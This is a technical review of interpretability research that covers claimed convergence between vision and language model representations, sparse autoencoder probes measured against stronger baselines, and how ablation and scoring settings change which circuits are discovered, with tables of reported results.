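In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why neighbours might match better than distances. They assume that models encode the same attributes of an item, such as "animal" or "outdoors", but weight them differently. Items that share many attributes are then close together in every model, while the exact distances vary. They also found that text models agree more about the neighbours of common words than of rare ones, which fits the idea that limited training data adds noise.

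### Do stronger language models still match better?

The claim of convergence depends more on agreement rising as language models get stronger than on how high the agreement is. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with the 1 million Wikipedia pairs. Stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better than weaker ones when the comparison used 10 nearest neighbours. The trend returned when it used the nearest 1%, so the original result concerns coarse neighbourhoods.

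They also checked whether the trend continues in newer models, keeping the original 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a line that predicts alignment from the scores of the 19 language models in the original study, then applied it to 36 newer ones. The table gives R². For the newer models, a value of 1 means that the line predicts their alignment perfectly, 0 means that it does no better than their average would, and a negative value means that it does worse:

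| Benchmark | 19 original models | 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old line still partly predicts alignment from the first two benchmarks, which are close to plain text prediction, but it fails on the four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. It already fit three of those four poorly, so there was little to extrapolate. A negative R² also doesn't rule out a trend among the newer models, because a flatter or shifted line would also produce a negative R². However, the plotted scores do seem to level off against all four sizes of DINOv2. Among the newer models without further training on instructions or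 reasoning, R² was negative on all six benchmarks.

In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of the problem to the captions. Wikipedia captions are short and often say little about what is in the picture. The team compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and correlated their alignment with their accuracy on MMLU:

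| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Detailed human descriptions (the DOCCI dataset) | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions, cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia captions from the original study | 0.46 |
| Short machine-written captions | 0.26 |

Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since the shortened descriptions did almost as well as the full ones. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists when captions are clean and informative. On the detailed descriptions, accuracy on ARC-Challenge correlated even more strongly with alignment (0.73), but accuracy on GSM8K had no significant correlation. The team suggests that arithmetic has less to do with what a picture shows.

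This only partly recovers the original finding. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.32 to 0.85 for the detailed descriptions and 0.04 to 0.74 for the Wikipedia captions, so the difference between the two might be due to chance. The study also addresses a different question from the one Koepke and colleagues asked. Its 21 models include older ones such as BLOOMZ, and if alignment rose among older models and then levelled off, the correlation across all of them could still be strongly positive. Fitting a line to the older models on DOCCI and applying it to the newer ones would test this directly. Every comparison also used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, so the recovered trend is again coarse.

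Better captions also raise agreement. On the detailed descriptions and on COCO, the best vision–language pairs scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained specifically to match images with text. Same-modality pairs reached about 0.5.

### Several captions for one image

The original study gave each image one caption, but people can describe the same photo in many ways. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of having several captions, using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image. As they added captions, the 10-neighbour score fell from 0.110 to 0.008. When they instead added up to 12 generated images for each caption, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012.

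This fall reveals little about the models. After the change, a caption's nearest neighbours are mostly other captions of the same image, while the image's nearest neighbours are still different images. The lists stop matching even though neither model's representations of the scenes have changed. CKA on the same data stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 as the team added captions. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this result as a limitation of the neighbour-based score, not as evidence against convergence.

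Counting extra captions as separate items lowers the score, but Kutlu (2026) raised it by averaging the captions' vectors, so that each image still counted as one item (*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*). One person may mention the dog in a photo and another the beach, and these differences add noise to any comparison based on a single caption. Averaging treats the captions as repeated measurements of one scene. For Pythia-6.9B, averaging five captions raised the 10-neighbour score on COCO from 0.118 to 0.211. On short video clips, averaging 20 captions raised it from 0.038 to 0.154.

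Kutlu also separated the noise from the underlying agreement:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of the images × reliability of the captions

Reliability is 1 if a model gives every caption of a scene the same vector, and it falls as the vectors differ more. For the COCO photos, the reliability of the images is 1 because there is only one version of each. The table compares three language models with a large DINOv2:

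| Language model | Caption reliability, photos | Observed, photos | Corrected, photos | Observed, video | Corrected, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 22 million parameters | 0.796 | 0.517 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.516 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.669 | 0.438 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.548 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.606 | 0.407 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.546 |

With single captions, the tiny MiniLM scores higher than both Pythia models, and the larger Pythia scores lower than the smaller one. After correction, MiniLM scores lowest and the two Pythia models score almost the same. MiniLM's developers trained it to give similar sentences similar vectors, so wording affects it less. A trend with model size can therefore reflect changes in sensitivity to wording, which explained almost all of the decline in the Pythia family.

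The correction depends on a model of the noise. Kutlu tested that model by using two captions to predict the result of averaging more. On video, the predictions for 6, 12 and 18 captions were off by at most 0.004 on average. On COCO, the errors were also small, but their uncertainty exceeded the limit Kutlu had set in advance. The corrected score measures agreement with what people typically write about a scene, which may leave out much of what a vision model represents.

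Kutlu also raises a problem with same-modality baselines. When two language models read the same caption, its particular wording inflates their similarity. On COCO, the median CKA between language models was 0.574 when they read the same caption and 0.193 when they read different captions of the same image. The same effect probably inflates the baselines in the other studies somewhat. Correcting for noise raised the median to 0.865, so language models still resemble one another more than they resemble DINOv2. Similarity among vision models varies more. The best match for DINOv2 from another family scored 0.679 on the photos, barely above the larger Pythia's score, and one family of vision models scored only about 0.12.

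### What remains of the hypothesis

In a fine-grained comparison using 10 nearest neighbours among 1 million pairs, stronger language models no longer agreed with vision models more than weaker ones did. Fine-grained agreement also fell sharply overall. At 15 million pairs, vision and language models shared about one neighbour in 125, which is far above chance but too little to show that they have arrived at the same representation.

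At coarse scales, the trend turned out to hold in fewer cases. It holds among the original study's models, and also across a mix of older and newer models when captions describe their images well. Among the newer models alone, it partly holds when researchers measure capability by text prediction, but not when they use benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

Models trained separately on images and on text group things in partly similar ways. This coarse agreement held in a collection almost 15,000 times as large, after a correction for chance, and with different models. The stronger claim, that all these models are converging on a single representation, was an extrapolation from a score of 0.16.

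## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A neighbour score of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect by chance. Scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also need to be compared with chance, and with simpler methods. Many early SAE studies included no such comparison or a weak one, and several reported advantages disappeared when researchers added more tasks and better baselines.

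### Training a dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, one for each dictionary item, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder holds a direction for each item and rebuilds the original vector from them:

reconstruction = activation of item 1 × direction 1 + activation of item 2 × direction 2 + …

Training reduces the sum of two terms:

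loss = squared distance between original and reconstruction + λ × sum of the items' activations

The first term keeps the encoder from producing tidy labels that lose the vector's content. The second pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer types, such as TopK, instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 items for vectors of 2,304 numbers, with about 160 items active at a time in most comparisons.

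The superposition hypothesis led researchers to expect the items to match the model's own concepts. If each activation is a sum of a few concept directions from a large stock, a dictionary of those directions would reconstruct activations accurately with few active items. But other dictionaries might do equally well or better. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always occur together, so the activation is always (1, 1). Two separate items rebuild it with a sparsity penalty of 2. One item that points diagonally between them rebuilds it just as well with a penalty of 1.41, so training favours the merged item. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method trained only on reconstruction can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions.

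### Wins on single tasks

Early SAEs trained on small language models had features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers soon trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. There was less evidence that SAEs were useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found only a few practical successes. One team had removed a bias from a classifier, another had found unwanted preferences in a model that rates answers, and a third had stopped a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) when labelled data were scarce. Each team studied a single example, and their baselines varied in strength. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had also reported that probes on SAE features slightly outperformed ordinary probes, again on one dataset.

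Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a simple classifier on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the model's raw activations.

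"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tests whether practitioners get better results on new data when SAE probes are among the methods they can choose from. For each dataset, the practitioner tries every available method and keeps the one with the best score on validation data. In standard conditions, with plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new data would be slightly lower than without SAE probes.

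Because validation scores are noisy, a method can win on some datasets without helping overall. Suppose the SAE probe is really 1 point worse than the best baseline on every dataset, and the measured difference is off by about 1 point in either direction. The SAE probe would then win on about 18 of 113 datasets by luck. On those 18 it would appear half a point better, but on new data it would be 1 point worse. A paper about any one of them would report a success. Real wins on a few datasets could also be offset by wrong choices on others.

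SAE probes might still help when an ordinary probe has too little good data to learn from, so the team tested four harder conditions:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Imbalance: "yes" examples make up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels are wrong.
- Shifted data: the test examples differ from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

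SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three settings, although the practitioner would have chosen them on up to 40 datasets. When the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than plain logistic regression, though the team tested this on only eight datasets. One SAE feature had looked like it represented the concept of a living room but was closer to a detector for the English phrase. It detected "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but reached only 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French.

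### Weak baselines

Testing on more datasets can't correct for a baseline that is too weak, because the method under test will keep beating it. Kantamneni and colleagues ran into this problem. Their first SAE probes read only the last token of each prompt and beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The rate rose to 19.6% when the probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, as Bricken and colleagues had done, but the baselines still read only the last token. Once the team added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the exact rates are uncertain.

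Bricken and colleagues also used the whole prompt for their baseline, but they took the highest value of each raw dimension, which works poorly. The small advantage they found could come from that choice or from an unusually favourable dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this because they didn't have the dataset.

The forum post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes several cases in which SAEs seemed promising but lost their advantage once the team searched seriously for a better baseline. One commenter objected that the team had used the same layer for every task. The commenter argued that if a concept is not cleanly represented at that layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals, while an SAE probe uses only a few latents. Someone replied that this was true in principle but doubted that it made much difference.

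### Harmful requests and the carried digit

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether they were competitive on a useful task. In a March 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described training probes to detect harmful requests to a chat model, then testing them on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data.

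Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probes. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

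This result covered one concept, so on its own it is no broader than the early successes. The team said it was not enough to justify changing direction, but several other groups had reported similar failures, and the team gave basic SAE research lower priority. It still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations.

Probing only tests whether information is readable. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help locate information the model uses. In one task, they looked for the carried 1 in addition. They took the part of the activations thought to represent whether a 1 is carried, and copied its values from "30 + 47", where nothing is carried, into "17 + 25". If they had found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

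They could select that part from the raw dimensions of the vector or from the items of an SAE, and used the same selection method for both. They also tried a supervised method that learns new directions for the variable, and a crude baseline that copies the whole vector. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer, in percent, averaged over layers:

| Variable | Model | Supervised directions | Raw dimensions | SAE items | Whole vector |
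|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions | Gemma 2, 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | Llama 3.1, 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried digit | Llama 3.1, 8B | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2, 2B | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | Llama 3.1, 8B | 54 | 52 | 51 | 48 |

SAE items were usually worse than raw dimensions and almost never better. The continent result for Gemma is an exception, where they were better by one point. This weakens the case for SAEs, because researchers developed them on the assumption that raw dimensions mix unrelated concepts, which is now disputed for neurons. The success of the supervised directions shows that better units than raw dimensions exist in several of these tasks.

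### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's score comes from what it has learned. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B alongside three restricted versions:

- Fixed directions: the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Nearly fixed directions: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
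- Fixed encoder: the patterns that activate each item stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single item, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The interpretability score came from the same kind of easy test that Tigges and colleagues used for neurons, in which a language model had to use an item's description to tell text that activates the item from random text.

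The headline figures take the best restricted version for each measure. No single version matched the trained SAE on all of them, as these results for one type of SAE show:

| Version | Share of variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Nearly fixed directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

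Guessing scores 0.5 on probing. An edit that changes nothing also scores 0.5, because the editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. The version with fixed directions therefore edits barely better than doing nothing. Across all the models, layers and SAE types in the main comparison, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 cases, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

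"Nearly fixed" directions can also still move substantially toward a concept during training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any concept the training favours, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The team also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity to a concept at about 0.3, and still got 0.637 on probing and 0.681 on editing. So the trained dictionary does add something, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that its items are the model's concepts.

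The team tested SAEs on synthetic data, where the true concepts were known. They created 3,200 concept directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each activation from about 20 of them, and trained four types of SAE with as many items as there were concepts. When all concepts were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no concepts, and one of these found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were common ones.

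On real activations, restricted versions of TopK again scored close to the trained one, so Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success is an artefact of the simple setup. This doesn't follow, because if the benchmarks don't distinguish real concepts from random directions, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find the concepts.

### Other seeds, other items

If SAEs recovered a model's true concepts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred when an SAE was retrained with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested larger SAEs and newer types of SAE. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the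 two encoder vectors and between the two decoder vectors.

In Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 items shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 items, the share was 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's items appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and the older type of SAE, which uses a sparsity penalty, was more stable than TopK. The earlier finding therefore applies only to small dictionaries of the older type. Some of the unshared items had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a convincing label doesn't show that another run would find the same item.

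SAEs can score well on benchmarks despite this instability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and probing scores were often close to the reference even at 5 million tokens. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched a feature in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random initialization. The overlap could be even lower with different seeds.

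In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 items, and measured how often each item of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, an item reappeared in about 75% of them. Most items reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none.

Removing a set of stable items also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable items, a ratio the team chose to make up for the unstable items' lower frequency. Unstable items tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capitals. As a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so different seeds seem to divide up the same information differently. That part of the space is large, though, with an effective size of around 60% of all dimensions.

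The team then pooled items from several runs, kept the most stable ones, and built a new SAE from them. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal SAE and remained competitive on benchmarks. A researcher who can train several SAEs can therefore avoid many of the seed-dependent items. It is unclear whether this works as well for dictionaries of 131,000 items, where Paulo and Belrose found much less overlap.

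### Are the benchmarks at fault?

If the benchmarks are unreliable, they might underrate SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the standard suite. He argues that two of them should not be used at all. Under some settings, both gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. In a synthetic test, one also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

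The other measures were noisy. Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE to find the smallest difference between two single scores that a researcher can trust, which was 0.035 for probing with one item and 0.016 for interpretability. As a rough guide, the gap of 0.03 between trained and restricted dictionaries is too small to trust in a single comparison on probing, but large enough on interpretability.

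The 113-dataset study's main finding against SAEs still stands, because the version of probing based on those datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit. But the audit does weaken another of the study's negative findings. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Chanin found that variants of one SAE type are hard to tell apart even with the best measure, so small real improvements could easily go unnoticed.

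### Searching for unknown concepts

Most of these tests start from a concept the researcher has already chosen, such as harmful intent. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody knows in advance, such as what biases a model's decisions or which details in medical data predict an outcome. An ordinary probe can't begin such a search because it needs labels for a concept. One commenter on the probing team's post argued that even an ideal SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might lose to ordinary probes on the 113 datasets and still be extremely valuable for tracing circuits.

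SAEs have had some practical uses. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trained an SAE on contextual word representations, combined with the probabilities that language models gave those words, to find specific kinds of text on which one model outperforms another. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before the main comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probes too.

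Stronger baselines have also weakened the case for using SAEs to find flaws in datasets, though less. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that separated AI-written from human text mainly by responding to punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI texts in the dataset ended with a full stop more often. They later found that an ordinary probe, run over millions of tokens of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. But an ordinary probe gives only one direction, and the team thinks it could miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest signal. An SAE provides many candidates at once, and public tools already describe them. The team suggests that SAEs might win a timed contest to find such problems.

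## Analysis settings that change the answer

In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, how often SAE probes beat ordinary probes depended heavily on how both kinds read each prompt. Every interpretability study involves settings like this. Even after choosing a model, task and tool, a researcher has to decide how to ablate, which score to use and where to set the cutoff. Several options are usually defensible, but a study normally reports only one combination. This freedom, known as analytic flexibility, matters even if nobody cherry-picks, because a researcher who fixes every setting before seeing any data still reports only one of many possible results.

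### Running every reasonable analysis

Psychologists use multiverse analysis, introduced by Steegen et al. (2016), to measure how much a result depends on analysis settings. They list the reasonable options at each step, run every combination and report all the results. Steegen et al. applied it to a published finding that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women in relationships (p = 0.012). That analysis required deciding which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, whether a woman who is dating counts as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. took most of their alternatives from earlier papers by the group that published the finding. Of 120 combinations, 7 gave a significant result, about as many as expected if there were no effect.

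Registering the analysis in advance stops researchers from choosing settings by their results, but the published number still comes from one combination of settings. The multiverse method has a different weakness: somebody has to judge which options are reasonable. Short et al. (2026) note that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on a strong theoretical rationale.

### Zero or the average

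Ablating an attention head can mean at least three things. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output from another prompt. Zero ablation removes everything the head contributes, while the other two keep whatever part of the output is the same on every prompt.

In a forum experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the choice between zero and mean ablation determined whether a circuit appeared to exist. The experimenter had trained an SAE with a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time, and ablated the heads of layer 12 one by one to see which of them drives it. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, and the experimenter began to write this up as a clean link between one head and one feature. But mean ablation of the same head raised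 the activation by 7%, and no head lowered it noticeably under that method. Heads never output exactly zero during training, so the 57% drop may mostly be a reaction to an unfamiliar input. The two methods don't always disagree, since ablating head 6 lowered another feature's activation by about 30% under both. The effect sizes come from one run on one layer.

Yavuz (2026) found a similar case in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Qwen3-0.6B had to pick the right capital from two options, and Yavuz selected the 12 neurons that mattered most under zero ablation. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 still reduced the margin by 24%. But giving the neurons their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, probably because those values were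 nearly the same. A typical activation was 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. The model needs these neurons to be active, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular capital.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation settings. They list six choices:

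- the units: layers, attention heads, neurons or dictionary items
- whether to ablate a whole component, one connection or a complete path
- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

A later study retested the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. In the original study, by Wang and colleagues, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference between the correct and wrong names. Scores were much higher when the retest ablated connections instead of whole components. The version that best matches the original claim uses the token positions that the circuit specifies, and its median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and some combinations of settings gave values below 0%, meaning that the circuit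 preferred the wrong name.

The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers can even depend on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 80% and 300%, which average 190%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on single prompts.

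Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless because the score divides by the size of the model's own effect, which is close to zero on some prompts. In their tests, the worst scores came from prompts with small effects, while the undivided difference between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts with larger effects. This doesn't explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, which were measured with KL divergence and so involve no such division.

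Miller and colleagues say that some settings have no single right choice, because the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include whatever tells the model that a name comes next. Mean ablation preserves that information, so it tests only how the model picks the name. There can be no single right choice even when the algorithm is known. In a tiny transformer that researchers compile from a program instead of training, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, which makes the connection part of the circuit, but resampling leaves the information intact, so under that definition the connection is excluded. An earlier study tested three search methods based on resampling against the circuit defined by zeroing, and all three seemed to fail. When Miller and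 colleagues defined the circuit by resampling instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Automated searches usually give every connection a score, average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the highest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

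| What changed | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.56 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Surprisingly, resampling the original prompts with replacement changes the circuit more than paraphrasing them does, possibly because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts on average, with repeats making up the rest. The paraphrasing figure also excludes one of the three tasks, subject–verb agreement.

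The instability starts with the scores of individual connections, which vary widely across prompts. When the team computed each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a popular fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Because a cutoff on the average score determines which connections are included, a small change in that average can add or remove a connection.

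Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the year-completion task, two setups in the tuned Llama model produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Each circuit still gave the model's answer on about 80% of prompts. The overlap on the name task was even lower, at 0.071, but it is less informative because those circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts and so explained little of its behaviour.

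Some of this instability is avoidable. Wu and colleagues developed a better approximation, which often increased the overlap between circuits from different samples and never reduced it by much. Circuits still differed between templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group had almost nothing in common with those from the other. These circuits may still behave alike, as those in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study did.

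### Thousands of analyses of one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) applied the multiverse method to circuits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would submit the same account of how the model works. Mahale studied GPT-2 Small on the name task, using the software library of Miller and colleagues.

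Mahale took every option from published code and combined seven ways of scoring connections, seven kinds of ablation, up to four kinds of altered prompt, four measures of circuit quality, three cutoffs, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. One scoring method crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. No circuit met the cutoff in 8,279 of them (52%). For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how many components take part (sparse, moderate or distributed).

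The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different claims:

flip rate = 1 − (pairs with the same claim / all pairs)

Suppose five of ten specifications lead to the claim "early", three to "late" and two to "middle". Of the 45 pairs of specifications, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69.

In the study, the flip rate was 73.2%. It would have been about 89% if the nine claims that occurred had been equally common. The most common claim, that early layers dominate and many components take part, came from 41.1% of specifications. The second most common, that late layers dominate and few components take part, came from 28.5%. No single setting accounted for all the flips. The most influential setting was the quality measure, and when Mahale compared only specifications that shared the same one, the flip rate was still 59.4%. The claims also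 fail Mahale's proposed rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file.

Mahale says the two most common claims contradict each other. They do as statements about the model, but they describe circuits of very different sizes. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, which the counts imply was the "early, distributed" one. These circuits make up 87% of the cases behind that claim. A sparse circuit in the late layers could be part of such a large circuit. Size also affects the overlap between circuits, which was 4% for the median pair. If a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, the two overlap by 0.1%.

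### How pooling misled the study

Circuit size was a result of the analysis rather than a setting, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. This distorted the comparison with random circuits of the same sizes. Pooled over all specifications, the flip rate was 0.73 for discovered circuits and 0.68 for random ones, which made the search look less consistent than chance. Among circuits of equal size, the rate was 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones. This is another case of Simpson's paradox, with circuit sizes as the groups. Mahale reports both results and warns against drawing conclusions from the pooled one.

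| Connections | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and every block of neurons, so it always leads to the same claim. Circuits of that size make up 45% of the specifications, which makes the random set look consistent. About four fifths of all pairs compare circuits of different sizes, so the pooled rates mostly reflect size.

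The equal-size figures are averages over sizes, and circuits with 10 connections make up more than half of the pairs. Discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones up to 200 connections and less consistent from 500 to 2,000. The result for the larger circuits is little evidence about the search, because random circuits of that size are almost bound to be consistent.

The firmest result is from Mahale, who dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size. The layers still differed in 27% of pairs.

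Mahale also tested whether the circuits behave alike despite their differences. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. This evidence is weaker than it seems because accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. Circuits near 51% barely do better than guessing between the two names, so they will agree only by chance. For circuits that are nearly always right, a low kappa shows only that their few errors fall on different prompts.

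A careful researcher would reject a circuit that performs no better than guessing, so the 73% flip rate may overstate how much published claims vary. The rate also counts every specification equally, while real analysts may favour a few. The 52% of specifications without a circuit were spread unevenly across quality measures. One measure lost 0.3% of its specifications and another lost 78%, so a single measure accounts for 52% of the surviving set. The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so by the time of the paper.

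### Many explanations for the same evidence

If researchers agreed on every setting and had unlimited prompts, the circuits would stop changing from sample to sample, but several explanations might still fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

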